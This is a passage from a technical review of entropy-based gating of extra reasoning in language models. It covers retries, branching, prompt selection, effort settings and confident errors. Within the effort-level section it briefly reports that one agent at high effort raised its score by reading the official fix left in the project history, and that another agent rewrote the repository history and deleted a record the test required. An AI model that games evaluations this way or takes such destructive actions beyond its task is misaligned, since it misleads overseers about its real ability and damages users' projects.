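Llama 3.1-8B got 44 per cent of its first answers right, which is above its limit of 37 per cent, so retrying every answer lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points. A gate would help this model only if the answers it selected for retry were much less accurate than average. With DeepSeek-v3.2, retrying almost any selection of questions would improve accuracy.

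d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then sorted the answers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by average token entropy, using a slightly larger set of 464,000 pairs. In the 20 per cent of mathematics answers with the highest entropy, accuracy rose from 19.7 to 35.1 per cent, a gain of 15.4 points. In the rest it rose from 35.9 to 41.8, a gain of 5.8.

Most of that difference comes from starting accuracy. If the second attempt corrected and lost answers at the same rates in both groups, 23 per cent each, the formula would predict gains of about 14 and 7 points. High entropy thus marked answers more likely to be wrong, but there is little sign that it marked problems on which a second attempt works especially well.

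This also fits a statistical analysis in the same paper, which held constant the problem and whether the first answer was right. Over all 464,000 pairs, a rise of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 1.02, indistinguishable from no effect. The multiplier was 1.01 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for Llama 3.1-8B, where higher entropy went with slightly worse second answers. In a smaller test with the fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, it ranged from 2.2 to 2.5 across three similar cues. The paper does not explain the disagreement. The analysis probably understates how useful entropy is, because comparing answers to the same problem leaves out differences between problems, which a gate can use.

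Since both studies retried every question, the formula for random selection gives a comparison at an equal number of retries.

| Test | Share retried | No retries | Random retries | Entropy gate | Everything retried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, exam questions | 61% | 60.7% | 75.1% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, mathematics | 20% | 32.7% | 34.2% | 35.8% | 40.4% |

In mathematics, the gate gained 3.1 points, twice as much as random retries would. The gain was small because 60 per cent of the possible improvement lay in answers below the entropy threshold, which the gate did not retry. With enough compute to retry every answer, it would be better not to use a gate. These figures come from one small model and a single set of 500 problems.

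### Changes of approach without a prompt

Reasoning models sometimes write "wait" and change their approach without an outside cue. If they did this when uncertain and it worked, an external gate would be unnecessary. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for such changes in more than a million answers. They counted a change only if the text contained a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judged that the reasoning had actually changed direction. On a sample of 20 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18.

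About 6 per cent of the answers contained a change of approach. In mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly 14 per cent of the time when it changed approach and 33 per cent of the time when it did not. Part of that gap exists because models are more likely to change approach on hard problems. Among answers to the same problem, the gap was about 8 percentage points.

High entropy did not make the changes reliably useful. Among the fifth of mathematics answers with the highest entropy, those with a change were 7.4 points less accurate than those without one, compared with 22.9 points among the remaining answers. With the problem controlled for, the effect at high entropy was indistinguishable from zero. On crosswords, high-entropy answers with a change were 0.6 points more accurate, a difference also indistinguishable from zero. Even at high entropy, answers with a change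 were 22 points less accurate in the larger Qwen2.5-7B and 9 points less accurate in Llama 3.1-8B.

Uncertainty did not reliably bring the changes about either. A rise of one standard deviation in entropy roughly doubled the odds of a change on crosswords but cut them by about 40 per cent in mathematics. This gives some reason to add the cue from outside, but the two results measure different things. The researchers added their cue to every answer, so they could measure its effect directly, whereas an unprompted change may only show that the model is already having difficulty.

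The results may not carry over to models that reason at length. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found the same pattern in GPT-4o and in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics answers were right 20 per cent of the time with a change and 54 per cent without. But the mathematics prompt limited answers to 750 tokens, which leaves little room for a model to abandon one method and complete another.

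### Showing the model its uncertain words

Sun's second prompt contains only a general statement that the answer was uncertain. *Entropy-Guided Loop* (Correa and de Matos, 2025) adds a report that lists the uncertain words. Its gate starts a revision if any of three conditions holds.

- The *perplexity* of the answer is above 1.4. Perplexity is the number e raised to the average surprisal of the tokens in nats, so 1.4 corresponds to an average of 0.34 nats.
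- At least one token has an entropy above 1.5 nats.
- At least three tokens had a probability below 0.5.

The report lists each uncertain token with its probability, the main alternatives and the three tokens on either side. In the researchers' example, the model is asked whether artificial general intelligence is likely by 2030. It wrote "likely" with a probability of 28 per cent, and the alternatives were "unlikely" (25 per cent), "possible" (20), "uncertain" (15) and "improbable" (12). The entropy is 1.56 nats, which exceeds the gate's threshold, so the model revises its answer using the report. The new version acknowledges the uncertainty.

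Correa and de Matos tested the method on GPT-4.1 mini, mostly with technical and open-ended questions. People rated the answers against those of a reasoning model, whose quality counted as 100 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 78.3 per cent alone and 94.7 per cent when it revised the 31 per cent of answers that the gate selected. This cost about a third as much as using the reasoning model.

The test did not include random selection, and the researchers did not try revising every answer, but the reported figures allow a rough upper limit on what random selection would have achieved. If revising every answer had brought GPT-4.1 mini up to the reasoning model's level, revising a random 31 per cent would have given about 85 per cent. The reported 94.7 per cent therefore implies that the gate found most of the poor answers.

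That conclusion is hard to rely on because the reported figures do not fit together well. In the researchers' sample of 50,000 tokens, about 10 per cent had a probability below 0.4. An answer of 100 tokens would have about ten of them, so the third condition should be met in nearly every answer of that length, yet the gate selected only 31 per cent. Correa and de Matos also estimate that the method adds about 12 per cent to the average waiting time, but their cost table lists 2 to 4 seconds for the plain model and 6 to 110 seconds with the method. They do not say how many people rated the answers.

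The most informative comparison kept the gate the same and changed the report. Quality fell from 94.7 to 89.8 per cent without the list of alternatives, and to 92.4 without the surrounding words. This suggests that the model benefits from a list of the other words it nearly chose. The effect of changing the gate is less clear. With perplexity as the only condition, quality was 87.3 per cent, but the gate also selected fewer answers (18 per cent), so the drop could come from fewer revisions or from a poorer choice of which answers to revise.

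### Branching at uncertain tokens

If the gate acts during generation, a retry can keep everything before the uncertain point, whereas a gate that waits for the complete answer requires regenerating the whole text at each retry. For example, if a 10,000-token solution branches at token 6,000, a second version of the same length needs only 4,000 new tokens.

*EAGer* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2025) applies the entropy trigger to parallel sampling, in which a model writes a fixed number of solutions, M, to every problem, but it begins with only one.

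1. At each token, a program calculates the entropy over the 20 most probable options.
2. If it reaches a threshold, the solution splits in two. One copy continues with the most probable token and the other with the second most probable, so the copies always differ.
3. Each copy can split again until there are M solutions. If no split has happened in the last 1,000 tokens, the program stops checking.

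The solution to an easy problem may never split, so the system generates one complete solution instead of M. It can use some of the saved computation on other problems. One version generates more solutions for problems that have reached the limit M. Another does so for problems on which every solution so far is wrong, which requires an answer key. The key is available during training on problems with known answers, but not when a user asks a new question.

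To justify the signal, Scalena and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 32 solutions to each problem in five benchmarks. The average entropy of the most uncertain 0.1 per cent of tokens in each solution correlated at −0.55 with the share of correct solutions, so problems with high entropy peaks tended to be harder for the model. This correlation is across whole problems and does not show that solutions go wrong at the peaks.

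The table gives results for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. "Solved" means that at least one solution was right.

| Model | Method | Problems solved | Average share of solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3B | Parallel sampling | 53% | 6% |
| SmolLM 3B | EAGer, branching only | 43% | 26% |
| SmolLM 3B | EAGer with answer key | 73% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | Parallel sampling | 80% | 62% |
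| Qwen3 4B | EAGer, branching only | 77% | 61% |
| Qwen3 4B | EAGer with answer key | 83% | 69% |

For Qwen3 4B, the three methods solved 24, 23 and 25 problems, so the benefit is mostly reduced computation rather than better accuracy. The larger gain for SmolLM, from 16 problems to 22, depends on the answer key, which lets the system make extra attempts only where they are needed and ensures that an extra attempt never turns a solved problem into an unsolved one. Scalena and colleagues report that, without the key, their method solves up to 12 per cent more problems than parallel sampling and uses 64 per cent fewer tokens. Even this measure depends on someone being able to recognise the right solution among several.

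The jump in SmolLM's average share of correct solutions, from 6 to 26 per cent, is too large to come from branching at better places alone. Part of it may come from EAGer always taking one of the two most probable tokens when it splits, while ordinary sampling sometimes picks an improbable token at those points and leads a small model into errors.

Comparing EAGer with parallel sampling therefore doesn't isolate the contribution of entropy, because the two methods differ in how many solutions they produce, where those solutions diverge and how they choose tokens there. Splitting at random tokens, with the same number of splits and the same two-token rule, would isolate it. Some of EAGer's splits may also reflect length more than difficulty, since a long solution has more chances to contain a token above the threshold.

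### Branching with a second model as judge

*Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) builds on beam search, which extends several partial solutions, or beams, step by step. With the paper's setting of four beams, ordinary beam search writes four versions of the next step for each beam, 16 in all. A *process reward model*, a separate model trained to judge individual reasoning steps, scores the 16 versions, and the best four become the new beams.

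With the entropy gate, a beam gets several versions only if it is uncertain. A program checks every token of the next step. If the entropy passes a threshold, the system goes back to the first such token and writes four continuations from there. Otherwise, the beam gets one continuation. If U of the K beams are uncertain and each uncertain beam gets W versions, the number of candidates is at most

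K + (W − 1) · U

If one of four beams is uncertain, the system generates 7 candidates instead of 16. It deletes duplicates before the process reward model scores the rest.

Li and colleagues motivate the design by reporting that 39 of the 50 entropy spikes they examined led to a flawed reasoning step. That proportion is high, but it needs to be compared with the error rate for steps without a spike. If small models get most steps wrong on hard problems, 39 out of 50 would be unremarkable.

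The tests covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks and two levels of a financial analysts' exam. Gated search was more accurate than ordinary beam search in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and test, equal in two and less accurate in eight. On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 82.4 per cent with both ordinary generation and beam search, and 84.2 per cent with gated search. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.8 per cent with ordinary generation, 60.2 per cent with beam search and 62.2 per cent with gated search. For the smallest Llama model, beam search was more accurate than gated search on three of the five tests. Gated search was 31 to 75 per cent faster than beam search on the mathematics benchmarks.

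The gate thus matched the accuracy of a full search with less computation, and sometimes exceeded it. Most of the gain over ordinary generation probably comes from the search and the process reward model, since beam search without a gate scores nearly as well, especially with the Llama models. The comparison also mixes the effect of using entropy with the effect of branching in the middle of a step, because ordinary beam search always branches at the start. A test that went back to a random token with the same number of beams would show whether entropy finds better places to branch. The threshold needs tuning for each subject, and the process reward model has 7 billion parameters, more than most of the models it helps, so the method suits subjects that already have a good process reward model.

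### Averaging entropy, changing models and stopping early

EAGer and Entropy-Gated Branching react to the entropy of a single token, and a single spike often reflects a choice of wording. ARES, a method that adapts the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, reduces this noise by averaging entropy over a window of consecutive tokens. Suppose there are several plausible ways to open a sentence, with 2 nats of entropy at the first token and 0.1 at each of the next three. The average over the four tokens is about 0.6. If the uncertainty is instead about how to continue the argument, the four values might be 1.2, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.0, which average 1.1. A threshold of 1.5 nats on single tokens fires only in the first case, and a threshold of 1 nat on the average fires only in the second. But averaging can hide one decisive token, such as the year in the sentence about a treaty.

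Entropy Adaptive Decoding switches between models during generation, using a running measure of entropy. A small model writes while entropy is low, and a larger one takes over when it rises above a threshold. The larger model may write only a few passages of an answer, whereas IDPR sends whole questions to a slower model. If the larger model uses five times the computation per token and writes a quarter of the text, the average computation per token is 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 times that of the small model, or 40 per cent of that of the larger one. The actual saving is smaller, because the larger model must also process the text the small one wrote before continuing it. Frequent switching also complicates the system, since both models must stay in memory.

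Low entropy can also be used to end a long chain of thought. EntroCut probes the model during its reasoning and stops the reasoning once the probe shows low entropy. Because this rule decides when to stop, the right baseline is stopping at a random point or a fixed length, with the same average token use, rather than a random gate. In a similar comparison for document search, Luo and colleagues found that a rule based on token entropy did little better than stopping at a random sentence.

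## When longer reasoning does not help an uncertain model

An entropy gate is based on the assumption that an uncertain model gains from more reasoning, but on some tasks reasoning makes the answers worse. Xia and colleagues built a gate that partly reverses the usual rule. It triggers reasoning when entropy is falling, and often triggers an immediate answer when entropy is rising.

### How EDRM decides

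The gate, called EDRM (Entropy Dynamics-based Reasoning Manifold), chooses between three prompts for the same model. The *direct* prompt asks for the answer alone. The *standard* prompt contains only the question, so the model may or may not explain its answer. The *chain-of-thought* prompt adds "Let's think step by step."

1. The model starts on the standard prompt and writes 64 tokens, while a program records the entropy of each, H₁ to H₆₄. If the answer ends before that, EDRM keeps it.
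2. The program adds up the 64 values to get the total, S.
3. It calculates the trend, V, which is the Spearman correlation between a token's position and its entropy. This correlation uses ranks instead of the values themselves, so a single spike has little influence. V is −1 if entropy falls at every step and +1 if it rises at every step.
4. It calculates the jitter, a, which is the average squared difference between neighbouring entropies divided by the variance of all 64. Jitter is near 0 when entropy changes smoothly and about 2 when the values come in random order.
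5. It applies this rule:

- direct, if V > k·a, or if V > 0 and S is above a threshold
- chain of thought, if V < −k·a
- standard, otherwise

For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, k is 0.07 and the threshold for S is 32 nats, an average of 0.5 nats per token.

Suppose the jitter is 1.5, which puts the boundary k·a at about 0.1. A trend of −0.3 then leads to chain of thought and a trend of +0.3 to a direct answer, whatever the total entropy. With a trend of +0.05, the model continues its standard answer if the total is 20 nats but has to answer directly if it is 40 nats. In the 40-nat case, a simple threshold on average entropy would add reasoning instead. Xia and colleagues interpret a high total without a downward trend as a sign that the model is unlikely to settle on an answer however long it writes.

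### Choosing by benchmark and by question

Xia and colleagues tested EDRM on 23,061 questions from 15 benchmarks. One version reads the openings for 50 sample questions and picks a single prompt for the whole benchmark. With Llama-3.2-3B, this version answered 59.87 per cent of questions correctly using 113 tokens per question. Chain of thought on every question scored 60.20 per cent with 252 tokens, and the standard prompt scored 59.89 per cent with 194 tokens.

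The other version chooses a prompt for each question. The table compares both versions with a random choice between two of the prompts, in proportions that use the same number of tokens. The results for the random choice are calculated from the reported figures. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, with tokens per question in brackets where they differ.

| Model | Standard prompt for all | EDRM, by benchmark | Random, same tokens | EDRM, by question | Random, same tokens |
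|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.9 (194) | 59.9 (113) | 56.0 | 58.9 (177) | 59.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 (127) | 67.3 (164) | 66.6 | 65.1 (150) | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 (241) | 71.7 (192) | 69.5 | 71.6 (241) | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.9 (518) | 76.4 (335) | 74.1 | 76.8 (398) | 76.1 |

Choosing by benchmark beat random choice on all four models, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. Choosing by question ranged from 1.3 points worse than random choice to 0.7 points better. The shape of the entropy curve therefore seems useful for identifying the kinds of task on which reasoning helps, but hardly useful for identifying individual questions. Choosing by benchmark also requires someone to sort the questions by kind beforehand, which can't be assumed for a general chatbot.

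One reason is probably noise. If 64 entropies come in random order, their trend has a standard deviation of about 0.13, while the boundary k·a is 0.14, so more than a quarter of openings with no real trend would cross it. Averaging over 50 questions cuts the noise by a factor of seven. A small network that Xia and colleagues trained on all 64 entropies did no better than the handwritten rule, so the rule is not the main problem. On questions outside its training set, the network scored 58.9 per cent with 179 tokens.

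Removing the condition on the total raised accuracy in three of the four models, by up to 0.9 points, and increased token use in all four. The condition saves computation, but the results do not support the idea that it protects the model from misleading reasoning.

### Results that use the answer key

Xia and colleagues report their highest accuracies with a configuration called "Full", which scores 63.63 per cent with Llama-3.2-3B. When EDRM chooses the standard or chain-of-thought prompt, Full also has the model write a direct answer, and it counts the question as correct if either answer is right. They acknowledge that this requires the true answer, which a user would not have.

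In practice, a user could get 58.87 per cent accuracy without the extra answer, or 59.59 per cent with a rule that switches to the direct answer when the probability of its least probable token is above a threshold. Both figures are below the standard prompt's 59.89 per cent, and the saving is only about 15 tokens per question. Even combining five signals and setting the threshold with the answer key recovered at most 1.18 of the 4.76 points that separate Full from EDRM without the extra answer.

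When the direct and reasoned answers disagreed and only one was right, the reasoned answer was right 3 to 8.6 times as often as the direct one, depending on the model. A rule that prefers the direct answer therefore has to be very selective to improve accuracy.

### Graduate-level questions and arithmetic

GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Xia and colleagues used 448 of them and got these results (per cent correct).

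| Model | Direct | Standard | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2 | 33.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 36.2 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 48.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 60.9 | 77.7 | 75.7 |

The smallest Llama model showed some knowledge of the subject when it answered directly, but not after writing an average of 767 tokens of reasoning. Some of the drop may come from replies that never stated a clear option, which the researchers counted as wrong. The two newer Qwen models gained between 10 and 17 points from reasoning on the same questions. The better response to high uncertainty about a GPQA question, a short answer or a long one, therefore depended on the model.

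Whether longer reasoning helps depends as much on the task as on the model. Compared with answering directly, chain of thought raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 8.4 to 74.1 per cent on school arithmetic, but lowered it from 75.5 to 72.5 per cent on questions about everyday physical situations. Arithmetic needs intermediate results that the model can't compute in one step, while a commonsense question mostly needs a judgement that the model has already formed.

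EDRM did not reliably find these differences. On GPQA with Llama-3.2-3B, it chose the direct prompt in five of eight trials with different samples. It made a larger mistake with Qwen3-4B on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it chose direct answers in six of eight trials although they scored 57.2 per cent against 84.1 for chain of thought. A threshold set by a different method avoided this mistake.

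### What the link with falling entropy leaves open

Xia and colleagues found that tasks with larger gains from reasoning tended to have falling entropy over the first 64 tokens. Because this correlation is across tasks, the kind of task could produce both. A worked arithmetic answer often opens by repeating quantities from the question and then carries out calculations in which only one next token makes sense, so its entropy would fall whether or not reasoning helps. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to show that questions with falling entropy gain more within one kind of task. The weak results for deciding question by question when to use reasoning suggest that the effect within a kind of task is small.

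The researchers also looked for the point in each opening where entropy changes most sharply. The median position was between tokens 9 and 28 in openings from benchmarks that EDRM assigned to chain of thought, and between tokens 33 and 38 in those it assigned to direct answers. But the researchers acknowledge that, because EDRM formed these groups from the same entropy curves, the difference can't confirm that the model has moved into a different state of reasoning.

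### Higher effort settings

Many commercial models let the user set how much they reason, often on a scale from "none" to "max". *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compared the settings of eight models on mathematics, GPQA questions and two sets of tasks for software agents. The study tests whether more computation reliably improves the answer, but it doesn't test an entropy gate because it didn't measure entropy.

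Longer reasoning usually helps on average. On the 198 hardest GPQA questions, GPT-5.6-luna, a small commercial model, scored 64.0 per cent with reasoning off, 81.8 per cent at low effort and 90.0 per cent at the highest setting tested. Most of the gain came with the first increase. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 81.8 per cent with reasoning off, dropped to 78.8 per cent at low effort and reached 90.0 per cent only at the highest setting.

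Models failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort, which the averages don't show. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at the "high" setting and 73 at "xhigh". At "xhigh" it solved five tasks that it had failed at "high", and failed eight that it had solved. At its highest setting, each of the eight models failed at least one task that it had solved at its lowest.

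These losses could be due to chance rather than to the extra reasoning. Each model ran each agent task only once per setting, and a task that it solves half the time at both settings will appear as a loss in a quarter of comparisons. In another set of 113 tasks, with four runs per setting, Sun and colleagues counted a loss only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. They still found losses between every pair of neighbouring settings in all five models. But even then, a task that succeeds 20 per cent of the time at both settings would count as a loss 24 per cent of the time, and the researchers say that the losses occur at rates comparable to chance. A user who pays for higher effort therefore gets a better chance of success on most tasks, but no guarantee on any particular task.

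Higher effort can be wasted, most clearly on tasks that a model solves at every setting, where the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Agents at high effort called the model more often, and each call processed the whole history again. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software projects, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at the top setting. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. In one comparison, GPT-5.6-luna without reasoning made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

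In the original SWE-Bench Pro, a software project's history sometimes contained the official repair. GPT-5.6-sol read that repair in 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at the top setting, and its success rate rose from 61.4 to 77.3 per cent. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1 per cent of tasks at both settings. The comparison is rough because it covers only 44 tasks, but for this model the whole apparent benefit of extra effort depended on finding the existing repair.

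Agents at high effort checked their work more, whether or not they succeeded. In a code repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at its highest effort setting but rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the test required. Its lower-effort run passed.

### Raising effort after a failure

Sun and colleagues then asked the models to choose their own effort level after reading the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. A simpler policy worked better, which was to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest only if an external test showed that the first attempt had failed. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6 per cent of tasks with this policy, compared with 83.0 per cent when it always used the highest setting, and the policy cost 17.4 per cent less.

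Part of the gain comes from having two attempts. The researchers checked this using the 113 tasks with four runs each. GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6 per cent with two attempts at low effort, at an average cost of $1.69; 76.8 per cent with a low attempt followed by one at the top setting, at $3.80; and 79.9 per cent with two attempts at the top setting, at $6.04. So raising the effort after a failure mostly saves money compared with always using high effort.

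The policy also depends on a test that reliably shows whether the answer is right. Such tests exist for much software work but for few other questions. Without one, the system needs a substitute, and entropy is one candidate. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) simulated a rule, fixed in advance, that raised effort on difficult software tasks when certain evidence appeared. The rule fired on 64 to 68 per cent of tasks, so it was barely selective. With Claude Sonnet 5 it did about as well as always using the "xhigh" setting, and with Claude Opus 5 it did worse than always using low effort. Results also varied widely between runs. In a rerun of ten tasks on which two settings had given different results, both settings solved six.

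### Answers that settle early

Longer reasoning can also fail to help because the model has already chosen its answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately, to record the answer they would have given at each point.

Qwen3-4B changed its answer while reasoning in only 32 per cent of queries, averaged over the study's datasets. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. The 32 per cent figure combines very different tasks. The model kept its first answer in 98 per cent of cases when it had to choose a software tool, in 59 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and in only 19 per cent of mathematics problems with numerical answers.

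The tokens after the last change of answer are also easier to identify once the reasoning has ended than while it is under way. A model that has kept the same answer for twenty sentences may still change it in the next one. Under the definition of the value of computation, checking an answer can be worthwhile even if the check usually confirms it, as long as the chance of finding a mistake is high enough.

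Datta and colleagues tested how much of this text a system could skip. They trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its current answer would match its final one, and stopped the reasoning when the prediction was confident enough. With Qwen3-4B, this saved 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On the numerical problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Stopping at random gave lower accuracy for the same number of tokens, so the activations contain information about whether the answer has settled.

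The same study tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, at two effort settings. Raising the setting from medium to high increased the text after the last change of answer from 284 to 584 tokens on multiple-choice questions and from 307 to 824 on numerical problems. The model kept its initial answer throughout about as often at both settings. Much of the additional effort therefore went into text written after the model had made its choice.

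The researchers did not record entropy, so we don't know whether the model was initially uncertain on the queries where reasoning changed its answer. An entropy gate could work only if it was. Even then, high entropy would predict only that the answer might change, and the change could be from right to wrong.

### High-entropy words and the length of reasoning

In models that already reason at length, high-entropy tokens tend to mark places where the text grows longer. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* tested how much the text after such places contributes. The researchers split a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems at stretches of high entropy, where words such as "wait" and "maybe" were common. They then deleted one or more segments from the end of each solution and had the model answer from what remained.

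Deleting the last segment removed 26.8 per cent of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 92.6 per cent. Deleting the last four segments removed 67.4 per cent and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The end of a long solution is thus often redundant, as Datta and colleagues also found, but the model needed some of the earlier segments. Cutting the same amount of text at ordinary tokens would show whether cutting at high-entropy stretches makes a difference.

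The paper also gives a mathematical model of the link. It defines the *effective branching factor* of a token as B = exp(H), with entropy H in nats. A token with H = 0 has B = 1, and one with two equally likely continuations has H = 0.69 and B = 2. The probability that the model starts another round of checking or backtracks is

q = 1 − exp(−αB)

where α is a positive constant. With α = 0.1, q is about 10 per cent when B is 1 and 33 per cent when B is 4. Under further assumptions, including that αB is at most 1, the expected remaining length L satisfies

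c₁B ≤ L ≤ c₂B

for two constants c₁ and c₂. Each additional 0.69 nats of entropy would then roughly double the remaining length. However, the formula for q already assumes that more entropy makes further checking more likely, so the result spells out the consequences of that assumption and is not evidence for it. Whether the additional text is useful is outside the model altogether.

The researchers used the idea to train shorter reasoning. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, and the shortest correct one sets a reference length. In longer correct solutions, training penalizes high-entropy tokens only beyond that length, because a change of direction before it may be necessary. This training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.9 to 68.7 per cent and cut its token use from 6,467 to 3,048. Laser, another method for shortening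 reasoning, reached 68.2 per cent with 3,794 tokens, so much of the gain is available without this rule.

An external gate that adds reasoning at every entropy spike would work against this training. Near the start of a solution, the extra reasoning might find an approach the model would otherwise have missed, but near the end it would often recheck an answer that is already settled.

### Why asking again gained more

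Asking DeepSeek-v3.2 its uncertain exam questions again raised accuracy by 23 points, while the chain-of-thought prompt barely improved on the standard prompt in the EDRM study. Much of the difference arises because DeepSeek-v3.2's first answers were unusually poor, which left it far more room to improve. Across the seven models Xia and colleagues tested, moving from direct answers to the standard prompt, which already allows some explanation, raised accuracy by 7 to 17 points, and moving from there to chain of thought changed it by between −0.2 and +2.0 points.

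The two gates also measure entropy at different times. The gate for asking again measures uncertainty about the answer itself, after a first draft. EDRM measures entropy over the first 64 tokens of a reply, before an answer is in view, when the model may be choosing between "To solve this" and "We need to find". Its entropy therefore includes much uncertainty about wording, and a falling trend is better evidence of the kind of text the model has begun than of its chance of being right.

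Finally, the model has to be able to solve the problem on its second attempt. DeepSeek-v3.2 is a large model and could solve most of the questions it had been uncertain about. Llama-3.2-3B did no better than guessing on GPQA after reasoning, so even a perfectly accurate uncertainty signal could not have made that reasoning worthwhile.

A designer can check whether reasoning helps on each kind of task by running the model with and without it on a sample of questions with known answers. Fifty questions are enough to reveal a gap like the 66 points on school arithmetic, but far too few to detect the 3 points that Llama-3.2-3B lost on everyday physics. A sample that small could easily show a gain there instead.

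## Wrong answers given with low entropy, and high entropy that does not matter

Deeper inference can improve only the answers that the entropy gate selects, and the gate makes two kinds of mistake. It misses *confident errors*, which are wrong answers with entropy below the threshold. It also raises false alarms, triggering deeper inference when the first answer was right and the high entropy came only from something unimportant, such as wording.

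Sun's test of a retry gate on exam questions shows how often both happen. The rates below are calculated from the accuracies Sun reports for questions above and below the threshold.

| Model | Wrong answers that the gate missed | Retries of answers that were already right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 11% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner | 40% | 32% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 23% | 78% |

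Lowering the threshold catches more errors but adds false alarms. The gate for DeepSeek-v3.2 missed few errors partly because it retried about three times as many questions as the gate for the reasoning version.

To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC is 1 for a signal that separates them perfectly and 0.5 for guessing. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to look more certain than right ones.

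### Why confident errors get past the gate

When one detail of a riddle is changed, a system may still give the well-known answer with 95 per cent confidence. Its memory of the original riddle produces both the wrong answer and the confidence. The entropy would be the same if the system gave 95 per cent to the right answer, so a gate that uses only the probabilities treats the two cases alike. Confident answers are still right more often than uncertain ones on average, but entropy can't show which confident answers are wrong.

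Sampling more answers does not add the missing information, because the samples come from the same probabilities. If a model gives a wrong answer 95 per cent probability, there is a 46 per cent chance that 15 samples all repeat it. More samples would estimate that probability more accurately, but they would not show whether the answer is correct.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters repeated the same wrong answer to trivia and science questions. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. They called the error repeated if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and scattered otherwise. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

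Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On 77 per cent of the GPQA science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48 per cent of those questions. A trigger that started deeper inference only when agreement fell below 80 per cent would therefore have missed about 70 per cent of the model's errors. It would have missed about 47 per cent of the errors made by GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate on the same questions.

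The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and again found more agreement in the larger model at equal accuracy. The models were not asked to reason. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39 to 28 per cent. In a smaller test of three Claude models, the largest was also the most overconfident.

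### A controller that stayed confident after gravity changed

Confident errors also appear when the environment changes after training. Li, in *RSCA*, gives an example from CartPole, a simulated task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A network trained at normal gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) failed when gravity rose to 15, yet the entropy of its choice of action stayed near 0.01 nats, where the maximum for two actions is 0.69. At an entropy of 0.01, the network gives one action a probability of more than 99.8 per cent.

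The standard version of the task gives the controller the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation speed of the pole, but not the strength of gravity. If gravity changes, a fixed controller therefore chooses as it did before in any given state, with the same confidence, although its actions now have different results.

Li used a different signal, the disagreement among five networks that learn to predict the next state, measured by how much their predictions differ. In CartPole, disagreement rose by 57 per cent in unfamiliar conditions. When it is high, the system switches to a slower planner that searches over sequences of future actions. On another simulated task, the system performed as well as one that always used the planner, while using it only about 60 per cent of the time.

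Li also tried a gate on the controller's own entropy, which failed in the opposite direction. An undertrained controller has near-maximum entropy in every state, so the gate kept switching to the planner. The controller then got too little practice for its entropy to fall, and the system stayed in slow mode for 99.5 per cent of episodes.

The example shows that low entropy can accompany complete failure, but not how often this happens. Li trained the fast controller with a penalty on entropy, which pushes entropy towards zero, and most of the tests used simple simulations. The planner also takes about 50 milliseconds per decision, too slow for many robots.

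### How reinforcement learning lowers entropy

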